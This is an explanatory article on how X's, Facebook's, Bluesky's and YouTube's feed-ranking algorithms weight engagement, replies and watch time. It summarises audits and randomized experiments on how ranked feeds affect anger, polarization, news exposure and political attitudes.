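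Twitter withheld the trained models that predict each reaction, because releasing them would violate users' privacy. Outsiders could therefore read the weights but not work out how a particular post would rank. The weights also went out of date. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* notes that X did not keep updating the 2023 code and in January 2026 published a new system run by Musk's AI company, xAI. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) found that release of little use for understanding the feed. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* reports that another release in May still omitted the numerical weights.

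X published its ranking weights in August 2026, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of that code, describes a model that predicts about sixty reactions. The reply weight had fallen again, except for original posts by a "mutual", someone who follows the user and is followed back.

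| Version | Like | Reply | Reply weight ÷ like weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, first version | 0.5 | 27 | 54 |
| 2023, revised | 0.5 | 13.5 | 27 |
| August 2026, most posts | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| August 2026, original posts by mutuals | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |

X has kept adjusting them. By early December 2026 the weight of a like was 0.708, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

A heavy weight does not necessarily give replies much influence, because people reply to posts far less often than they like them. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* concludes from the 2023 weights that controversial content "systematically outranks agreeable content", but that also depends on how often people reply to each kind of post. In a 2024 sample of X users, 6.8% of interactions were replies. If all the other interactions had been likes, and the model's predictions were right on average, replies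 would have made up 80% of the total score under the first 2023 weights, 66% under the revised ones and 42% under those of August 2026.

Some parts of the code affect how many different authors a user sees. In 2023 the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. The 2026 code reduces the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third, with a floor of 25%. It also penalises posts that closely resemble others near the top of the feed, and gives one little-seen post by a small account a chance to appear in around fifteenth place. The 2026 rules spread attention across authors, which helps source diversity. None of the adjustments that JOPR describes depends on a post's position on an issue, so ten authors who make the same argument can all keep their full scores if their wording differs enough.

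### What an angry reply teaches the system

A hypothetical user sees 400 political posts in a week, half from people she agrees with and half from people who infuriate her. She likes many posts from the first group and occasionally argues with the second. The table applies the revised 2023 weights to these actions.

| | Posts seen | Likes | Replies | Average score per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
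| Week 1, agreeable | 200 | 40 | 2 | 0.235 |
| Week 1, infuriating | 200 | 2 | 8 | 0.545 |
| Week 2, agreeable | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0.235 |
| Week 2, infuriating | 300 | 3 | 12 | 0.545 |

She gives the agreeable posts 20 times as many likes as the infuriating ones. But the infuriating posts score more than twice as high, because eight replies at 13.5 points each outweigh 40 likes at half a point each. The system learns from this and shows her more infuriating posts in the second week. Her habits stay the same, so she still replies to 4% of them. The second week's log contains 12 angry replies for the model to learn from, and half as many likes of agreeable posts as in the first week.

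Her total engagement, in weighted points, rises from 156 to 187. A team that ran an A/B test on that total would count the change as a 20% improvement, although her likes fall from 42 to 23.

With the general weights of August 2026, the scores are 0.15 and 0.205, so the infuriating posts still come first. The user could reverse the order by telling X that she is "not interested" in them. According to Mick, that reaction had a weight of −43.2 in August, so a predicted chance of about one in 800 that she would give it would cancel the infuriating posts' lead. A furious reply contains the same information, but the formula counts it in the post's favour.

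### An audit of the ranked feed

The example assumes that people reply mainly to what angers them, and it predicts that ranking by engagement will favour angry and hostile posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) found that this prediction held. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. In February 2023, a month before Twitter released its code, they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

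Participants then judged all of these tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. They rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the ideological leaning, any hostility towards political opponents, and how the tweet made them feel about each side. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

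| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

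The last two rows show how badly engagement worked as a proxy for what people wanted. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But participants in the study by Milli and colleagues rated the ranked feed's tweets only slightly higher overall, and rated its political tweets lower. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter wants people to come back. It made them a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

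Participants' own political views may have influenced how they judged the tweets' hostility and leaning, so the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, a language model, and got broadly similar results.

Because the comparison feed contained only followed accounts, people's choices of whom to follow do not fully explain the differences. The differences do not isolate the effect of ordering posts, since "For You" also adds posts from accounts people don't follow, and some of the extra anger may have come from those posts. The algorithm's true influence could also be larger than these figures, because it had already affected whom people followed and what authors wrote to get noticed, which both affect the chronological feed too.

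The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. Participants also read each tweet more closely than people scrolling a feed do. They reported their feelings immediately after reading, so the audit cannot show whether the effect on attitudes lasted. However, an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, described in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), found a lasting shift towards conservative opinions.

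### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement misrepresents people's preferences, a platform could instead ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the ratings they already had. Each person had rated about twenty tweets, and each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed the person's new feed, with ties broken at random.

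This simulated feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one ranked by engagement, and participants felt happier reading it. However, the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets from the other side. The feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. It did not improve readers' opinions of their opponents any more than the engagement feed did.

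A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide this. A feed has ten political tweets, five from each side. Two tweets from each side attack the other side. A new ranking replaces four of the five tweets by the reader's opponents, including both attacks, with neutral ones. The number of hostile tweets falls from four to two, which looks like a success if only hostility is measured. But the reader now sees one tweet by an opponent instead of five, and both remaining attacks are on the side she already dislikes.

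Stated preferences are therefore a better proxy for satisfaction than for pluralism. In earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. The usual explanation is that quick reactions are biased in ways people would reject on reflection. The Twitter data show the opposite pattern for political groups, perhaps because many people prefer their own side's posts even after thinking about it.

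The simulation could choose only from a pool of twenty tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users may welcome civil posts by opponents, but such a small pool may have contained few of them. A real platform could search through many thousands of tweets, but it would have to predict most of the ratings, because platforms seldom get users' preferences directly from surveys or from buttons such as "do not recommend".

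With only three possible scores for twenty tweets, many tweets tie. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply compared with both of the original feeds, even though the pool of tweets was the same. Exposure to the reader's own side did not increase. Users' ratings still came first in this version, but the tie-breaking rule reflected the researchers' judgement about what is good for a society, and a platform that adopted it would have to defend that judgement.

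### Values, likes and replies

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked for the reaction that moves the feed away from what users say they care about. It compared feeds with a standard psychological inventory of 19 basic values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in the inventory and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. The researchers then scored the posts for the values they expressed.

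Posts by the accounts that users followed reflected the users' own values. Overall, however, users' values correlated negatively with the values in the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify. Most posts in a feed could still agree with the user's values, because the correlation describes only which posts the algorithm favoured.

Replies are the most likely reason. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the meaningful mismatch appeared when people replied to posts. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from more common reactions. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the finding more broadly, saying that people tend to engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein's narrower account fits the details better,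 because most engagement consists of likes and reposts, which people mostly give to posts they agree with.

The pattern appeared in both parties but was stronger among Democrats, who replied to posts that conflicted with their values and then received more of them. Epstein said he did not know why. X may carry more right-wing content, which would give Democrats more to object to, or Democrats may be more willing to argue. In a general-audience article for Stuff, he and his colleagues wrote that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, which is consistent with either explanation.

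The study observed feeds without changing them, and X had not published its current weights when the data were collected, so it cannot show how much of the mismatch would disappear if replies counted for less. Some evidence came later from Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product. He wrote in August 2026 that the model predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", and that X knew people who replied angrily were being shown more of it. He said X had since given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

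The published code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts by mutuals, which makes the weight four times as large, not "15x". Under the August weights, strangers' posts also lose a quarter of their score.

| Post | Score before the boost | Score after the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable, by a mutual | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agreeable, by a newspaper she follows | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Infuriating, by a stranger | 0.154 | 0.154 |
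| Infuriating, by a mutual | 0.205 | 0.805 |

Her friend's agreeable post now ranks well above the stranger's provocation, as Bier said it would. The newspaper's post gets no boost because the newspaper does not follow her back, so it stays just below the stranger's. A post from a friend who infuriates her gains the most. The boost makes strangers' quarrels less prominent by favouring people the user already knows, much as Facebook's multipliers for closeness did in 2018, but it does not distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. When X introduced the boost in July, Bier gave a different reason for it. He said in Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) that friends had been appearing too rarely in people's replies, which made the replies feel like a battleground.

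In November 2026, X added labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, which Mick quotes, "predicted replies are not counted" when the system ranks such a post. Mick could not confirm that this penalty was active because one switch is missing from the public code.

Mick also found a disabled rule that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per 100 likes or unusually many clicks on its link. X calls this measure "negativity". It is another proxy, and its value for pluralism is doubtful because people also repost and click on important news.

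### When opposing posts count as diversity

A feed that shows people posts they disagree with could be doing what critics of echo chambers have asked for. If a user follows only people like herself, adding opponents' posts to her feed increases her viewpoint diversity, measured by a simple count of the positions she sees. Arguing with those posts is also a normal part of political life, and a public in which nobody replied to opponents would not be very pluralistic.

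The count of opponents' posts leaves out how the system chose them. If it picks the posts a user is most likely to reply to, it shows her the ones she finds hardest to ignore. She may pass over a careful argument for a lower speed limit but reply to a taunt about drivers. She then sees the other side often, but through its most provocative members, and learns little about why anyone holds the view. The audit by Milli and colleagues is consistent with this, since the ranked feed's tweets left readers with a lower opinion of the other side.

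More opposing posts can also make a feed less balanced, as in the two-week example, where the share of infuriating posts rose from half to three-quarters. Whether extra disagreement broadens a person's view depends on how much she was already seeing.

The Epstein study leaves this open because it measured values, not positions on issues. Two people who both care about safety may disagree about gun control. A mismatch between a user's values and those in their feed therefore doesn't establish that the user saw more viewpoints. If the algorithm amplifies the same few values for everyone, such as tradition and obedience to rules, users who don't share them will see something unfamiliar, but the range of what the whole audience sees may shrink.

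### Feeds ranked by chosen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, uses the same inventory of 19 values to build a feed. Users set a weight for each value, a language model estimates how strongly each post expresses it, and the system reorders the feed to match. Unlike the ratings in the Twitter audit, these weights apply to posts nobody has seen yet, so users don't have to judge every post.

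In a hypothetical example, a user gives protecting nature a weight of 0.8 and tradition a weight of 0.1, and the model rates each post from 0 to 3 on both values.

| Post | Nature | Tradition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to restore a wetland | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Farmer on replanting his grandfather's hedges | 2 | 3 | 1.9 |
| Defence of an old village festival | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

The wetland appeal ranks first and the festival last, as expected of a system that gives people more of what they value. The farmer's post ranks a close second, although he may vote differently from the user and a ranking by party or past likes might have hidden it from her. Feeds ranked by values need not divide people along party lines if enough posts combine values in this way.

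Feeds ranked by a user's values could still become very uniform. When 404 Media asked Epstein about echo chambers, he called a feed in which everything matches the user's values "a very scary and dark reality". He said he had no data but guessed that many people do want diverse content, and added that this may not be one of the 19 values. Tolerance is on the list, but giving it a high weight brings a user posts that praise tolerance rather than posts by people she would have to tolerate. To serve a wish for variety, the system would need a separate rule about the whole feed.

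Stanford HAI also mentions the possibility of algorithms that look for values shared across political divides and tools that give users more control. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, wants a balance in which feeds neither favour confrontation nor "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". He does not give the number that any system would need to aim for that balance.

### Predicted reading time

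In October 2026 Musk announced two changes to X's algorithm that focus on attention rather than replies. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes a new ranking model that better predicts how long a person will spend on a post, and a new retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. The retrieval model picks candidate posts and the ranking model orders them.

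Narayanan found no term in the 2023 formula for "dwell", the time a person lingers on a post. He approved, because such a term rewards "trashy content" that people can't help looking at. By August 2026, X's code included reading time, giving each predicted second a weight of 0.004. A like had a weight of 0.5, equal to 125 seconds of reading, but reading time can still add more to a post's score because some reading is nearly certain and a like is usually improbable. A predicted 30 seconds of reading adds 0.12 points, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10. JOPR warns that this is arithmetic on raw weights, and that the model may adjust its predictions before applying the weights.

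Giving reading time more weight could help writers whose readers seldom reply. If the invented user spent a minute on a long report about a hospital closure without replying, the report would receive 0.24 points for that minute under the August weights, more than the 0.205 for an average infuriating post.

The two new models may favour different posts, though. Almost everyone who starts a one-line insult finishes it, in perhaps three seconds, while most readers may abandon the hospital report halfway, even though they spend longer on it. If the retrieval model selects posts only for completion, it may leave out the report, which the ranking model would have placed high. Later rules that spread the feed across authors cannot restore it.

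X has not disclosed how much weight the new predictions carry relative to likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* adds that the announcement does not make clear whether all users have the new models, and that nothing in it suggests X is removing the older signals. Both outlets point out that a heated argument can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation, a weakness reading time shares with YouTube's watch time.

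Musk posted a chart with the announcement showing the total seconds users spend active on X each day, and wrote that the figure was reaching new highs almost daily. He gave no evidence separating the effect of the new models from that of other changes. The total would rise equally whether people spent an extra minute on the hospital report or on a quarrel underneath it.

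## Experiments that switched ranked feeds on and off

To test whether a ranked feed changes people's opinions, researchers have assigned feeds at random and left people with them for weeks or months. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues could not show this. Comparing people who use a ranked feed with people who avoid one would not show it either, because the two groups may have differed from the start. On Facebook and Instagram in 2020, changing the feed altered what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On X in 2023, it changed some opinions, but only among people who switched to the ranked feed.

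### Three changes to feeds in 2020

Meta and a team of academics ran three experiments from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. They recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds, tracked their activity on the platform and asked them to complete five surveys. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the analysis.

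*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023). Another experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed.

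The researchers identified like-minded sources using Facebook's estimate of each user's politics, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A page's score was the average for the people who followed it or shared its posts. Sources on the other side of the scale from the user were "cross-cutting", and those between 0.4 and 0.6 were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting. The measure depends only on who posts, so a conservative cousin's holiday photos count as cross-cutting for a liberal user.

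The table shows the average make-up of Facebook feeds under each condition. The figures for the chronological and no-reshares feeds come from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). The last column is the remainder after the other two.

| Feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | All other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
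| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

People saw 2.6 like-minded posts for every cross-cutting one on both the standard and the chronological feed. Facebook's ranking had favoured sources with a clear political leaning over moderate and mixed ones, but it had not changed the balance between posts from a user's own side and posts from the other side. The imbalance probably comes from whom people befriend and follow. Removing reshares also left the ratio at 2.6. Only the experiment designed to reduce the ratio lowered it, to 1.3.

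Even that experiment mostly replaced like-minded posts with neutral ones. The average participant saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day and only about 16 more cross-cutting ones. Participants became more likely to react to each like-minded post they saw and less likely to react to each cross-cutting one. A ranking system that learned from those reactions would probably have moved the feed back towards its old mix.

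The experiments changed the kind of content people saw as well as its sources. The research team's press release, in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, reports that the chronological feed on Facebook contained 15.2% more political content, 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. Untrustworthy sources initially made up only 2.6% of the feed. People with the chronological feed also used Facebook about a fifth less than those who kept the ranked feed, as would be expected if the ranking held their attention.

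Removing reshares reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but also reduced political news by more than half. Guess pointed out that trustworthy news was more common among reshares than untrustworthy material. Participants without reshares scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on news knowledge. The chronological feed may have reduced knowledge by about half as much, according to the blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, although Guess and colleagues reported no significant change in political knowledge.

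### Why attitudes may not have moved

None of the three experiments detected a change in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Other political attitudes, such as positions on issues, did not change significantly either. In the like-minded experiment, Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 effects in subgroups, such as very ideological users, and none was significant.

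These results rule out all but small effects. Cunningham (2023) notes that the margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations in each experiment. Going by the US survey figures he cites, that is about 0.7 points on a scale where the gap between the parties grew from roughly 25 points in 1978 to 50 in 2020.

Cunningham argues that an effect this small could still be consistent with social media having a large effect on the country as a whole. Each experiment changed one person's feed but not their friends' feeds, and the surveys measured attitudes after about six weeks on average. He roughly estimates that the total effect could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would detect. An effect at the edge of the margin of error would then be 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, compared with a national rise in polarization of 1.1. He still doubts that social media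 caused most of the rise, because polarization began growing about 20 years before social media existed, grew fastest among people least likely to be online, and did not grow consistently in other countries.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist, objects that the experiments left out producers, who adapt what they post to the audience figures they see. Giving a few thousand Americans a chronological feed would not have changed the strategy of the Polish party that reportedly made most of its posts negative after Facebook's 2018 update.

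Nyhan and colleagues offer more ordinary explanations. Political posts were only about 7% of what the median user saw, people get information from many places besides Facebook, and opinions are hard to shift during a presidential campaign. They also note that they only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, for ethical reasons, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

### Meta's emergency measures

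The standard feed also changed during the experiments. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a separate Meta dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between election day and early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that Meta was deliberately changing to show less untrustworthy news, and their paper did not mention the measures.

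The measures probably do not explain all of the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the share of such content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them that share would still have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's. This calculation is rough because the drop covered only a little over half of the experiment, and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, since Bagchi and colleagues counted only links to news outlets.

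How the measures affected the results on attitudes is less clear. If the ordinary ranked feed affects opinions, a comparison with a temporarily restrained version could miss the effect. Facebook also stopped counting angry reactions that September, so the feed differed from the one its employees had criticised in 2018 and 2019.

People involved disagree about how open Meta was. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond this case, because researchers register their plans in advance but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms.

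### Switching X's feed in both directions

The Facebook experiments moved people off the ranked feed but did not move anyone onto it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes, which was possible because X lets users choose between "For You", which is ranked, and "Following", which was chronological at the time. The researchers did not need X's cooperation. In July 2023, the survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, asked which feed they already used, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two. Participants were paid to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

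Of these, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed, X's default, and 1,206 on the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, comparing people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. The percentages in the last column of the table below come from comparing each user's two feeds, so they differ slightly from percentages calculated from the averages.

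| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

In the ranked feed, conservative and liberal news outlets each lost more than half of their share, and activists on both sides gained. The feed therefore replaced professional reporting with campaigning, regardless of political side. Its posts had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed.

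The effect on the balance of viewpoints depended on the user's political affiliation. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political content in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one, so they saw somewhat more opposing content. Among Republicans and Independents, the share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, slightly further from an even split. A simple count of positions would show a small gain in viewpoint diversity for Democrats, even though ranking had removed most of the news from the feed.

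The effects on users appear below in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the outcome in the first column.

| Outcome | Switched to ranked feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Priority given to conservative policy issues | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
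| All questions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching to the ranked feed were statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarization, while switching to the chronological feed had no statistically significant effects. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the ranked feed's influence disappeared when people left it, those who switched to the chronological feed should have moved in a liberal direction by a similar amount, but they did not.

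The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The finding also depends on the smaller group of 1,206 people, of whom 580 switched.

### Accounts that users keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute their results to people choosing to follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed. People who switched to that feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not liberal ones. People who left it kept following the accounts they already followed.

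In an invented example, a user follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranked feed shows her three activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows them too. When she later switches to the chronological feed, 60 of its 160 daily posts are by the activists, because she still follows them and the feed doesn't limit how many posts it shows from each account.

The researchers found evidence of this in participants' chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people assigned to switch to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

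The X and Facebook results could be consistent if a ranked feed's effects persist after it is switched off. By 2020 most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed, so removing it for three months may not have undone its earlier effects. On X, switching the ranked feed off also had no effect on political opinions, so the two sets of experiments agree on the one change they both tested.

Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign which accounts people followed, so they cannot show that following activists caused the change in opinions. Only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed shared their account names. The Facebook study of like-minded sources is also some evidence against a build-up over time, since the effects it measured did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook.

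Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments that paid people to stop using Facebook, which removed posts from the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. One of these, by Allcott and colleagues, is widely cited as showing that leaving Facebook reduces polarization, but Cunningham disputes this reading. The largest part of the reported effect came from a question about what news people had seen in the past four weeks, and neither of the study's two measures of affective polarization changed significantly.

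### Other explanations for the difference

People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one than other users would. In the X experiment, they were slightly older than those who used the ranked feed, more often had a degree and more often used X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and got similar results, but could not match them on personality. People who turn off a default setting may value control more than most, and may respond differently when it is taken away. Many of these users had probably also seen the ranked feed before they turned it off, so the experiment may not have captured their first exposure to it.

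The platforms differ as well. About half of the posts in the X feeds were political, compared with 13.5% of content in the Facebook feeds, although the researchers classified posts differently. The survey questions also differed. Questions about a current criminal investigation or a foreign leader may pick up changes that questions about long-standing loyalties do not.

Gauthier and colleagues also had to rely partly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. In the final survey, 85.4% said they had done so always or most of the time. The figure was 89.2% among people with the browser extension, whose setting the researchers could see, but people willing to install an extension may be unusually cooperative. When participants ignore their assignment, the groups become more alike and effects usually look smaller. Poor compliance is therefore unlikely to have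 produced the shift towards conservative views, but it could have helped to hide an effect of switching the ranked feed off.

### What a chronological feed can be compared with

Researchers often use a chronological feed as a baseline because it doesn't rely on predictions about the user. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), for example, measures how much X's ranked feed amplifies a type of content relative to the chronological one. A score of 0% means that both feeds contain it at the same rate, so a ranked feed can score 0% and still be completely one-sided if the user follows only one side.

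The Facebook figures show how such a measure can mislead. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed amplified like-minded posts by 12% and cross-cutting posts by 11%, and both increases displaced posts from moderate and mixed sources. Someone who saw only one of these figures might conclude that ranking had built an echo chamber or weakened one, depending on which figure they saw.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which users see only prominent accounts that they have already retweeted. In this model, users spread their engagement more evenly across those accounts than they do with a ranked feed, which concentrates it on the accounts that similar users like. The model does not allow users to discover new sources.

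The experiments also show that what people see can change substantially without changing their measured attitudes. On X, the share of posts from news organisations in one feed was less than half that in the other, yet affective polarization did not change. Reduced exposure to news matters for pluralism whether or not people's feelings about the other party change.

### Separating engagement from other choices

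A test of a whole ranking system cannot show which part of it caused an effect. People in the X experiment gained or lost the heavy weight on replies, the boost for paying subscribers and the posts from unfollowed accounts all at once, along with any changes X made during those seven weeks.

Gauthier and colleagues' data therefore cannot show whether conservative posts gained because they attracted more engagement or because of choices by X's owner. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, since the most engaging political content at the time happened to be conservative. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content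 well before Elon Musk bought the company, but they also say that effects like the ones they found depend on the owner's preferences.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing the ranking system themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one used a ranking rule the team had designed.

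The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. On Facebook in 2020, the ranked feed contained less political content than the chronological one. Facebook's ranking included Meta's decisions about politics and misinformation, so its results are a poor guide to the effects of ranking by engagement alone.

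People with the engagement feed on Bluesky came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly. Bluesky's users lean left, which limits how far the result applies elsewhere. The experiment tested engagement ranking as a whole, so it did not isolate the effect of any one metric. That would require two feeds that differ only in that metric's weight, such as the weight on replies. Platforms can run that test on their own users but seldom publish the results.

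## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube, which Google owns, made watch time its main target in 2012, well before X added reading time to its formula. It has been correcting for the metric's faults ever since. Recommendations drive around 70% of YouTube views, according to Brookings, so the choice of target affects most of what people watch there.

### Why watch time replaced views

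YouTube originally designed its search and suggestion features to generate views, which rewarded any video that got people to click. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer in charge of search and discovery, gives an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a thumbnail that seems to show the court, but the video is of someone in a bedroom talking about tennis. The next suggestion is another fan talking. By the time she finds the match, she has added a view to several videos she didn't want.

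On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in which videos it suggested. Views immediately fell by 20%, but Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that as many people were visiting as before and that they were watching for longer. By May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, although some of that rise may have come before the switch. YouTube later extended the change to search results, and described the outcome as "less clicking, more watching".

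YouTube took longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, but it also had commercial reasons to want it. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), YouTube wrote that longer viewing gave creators more chances to earn money. The company also wanted some of the hours that households spent watching television. Watch time could therefore rise because YouTube served viewers better or because it took up more of their evening.

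Some creators responded by making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made theirs longer to accumulate more watch time. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire, because it was counting how much a video added to a whole viewing session, including whatever the viewer watched next.

YouTube also set an internal goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. In 2012 people were watching about 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day, so the goal required more than a sevenfold increase. Most of that increase had to come from more viewers or longer visits, because removing misleading thumbnails could add only a small part of it. Engineers could compare any two projects by the hours each would add. YouTube reached the goal in 2016.

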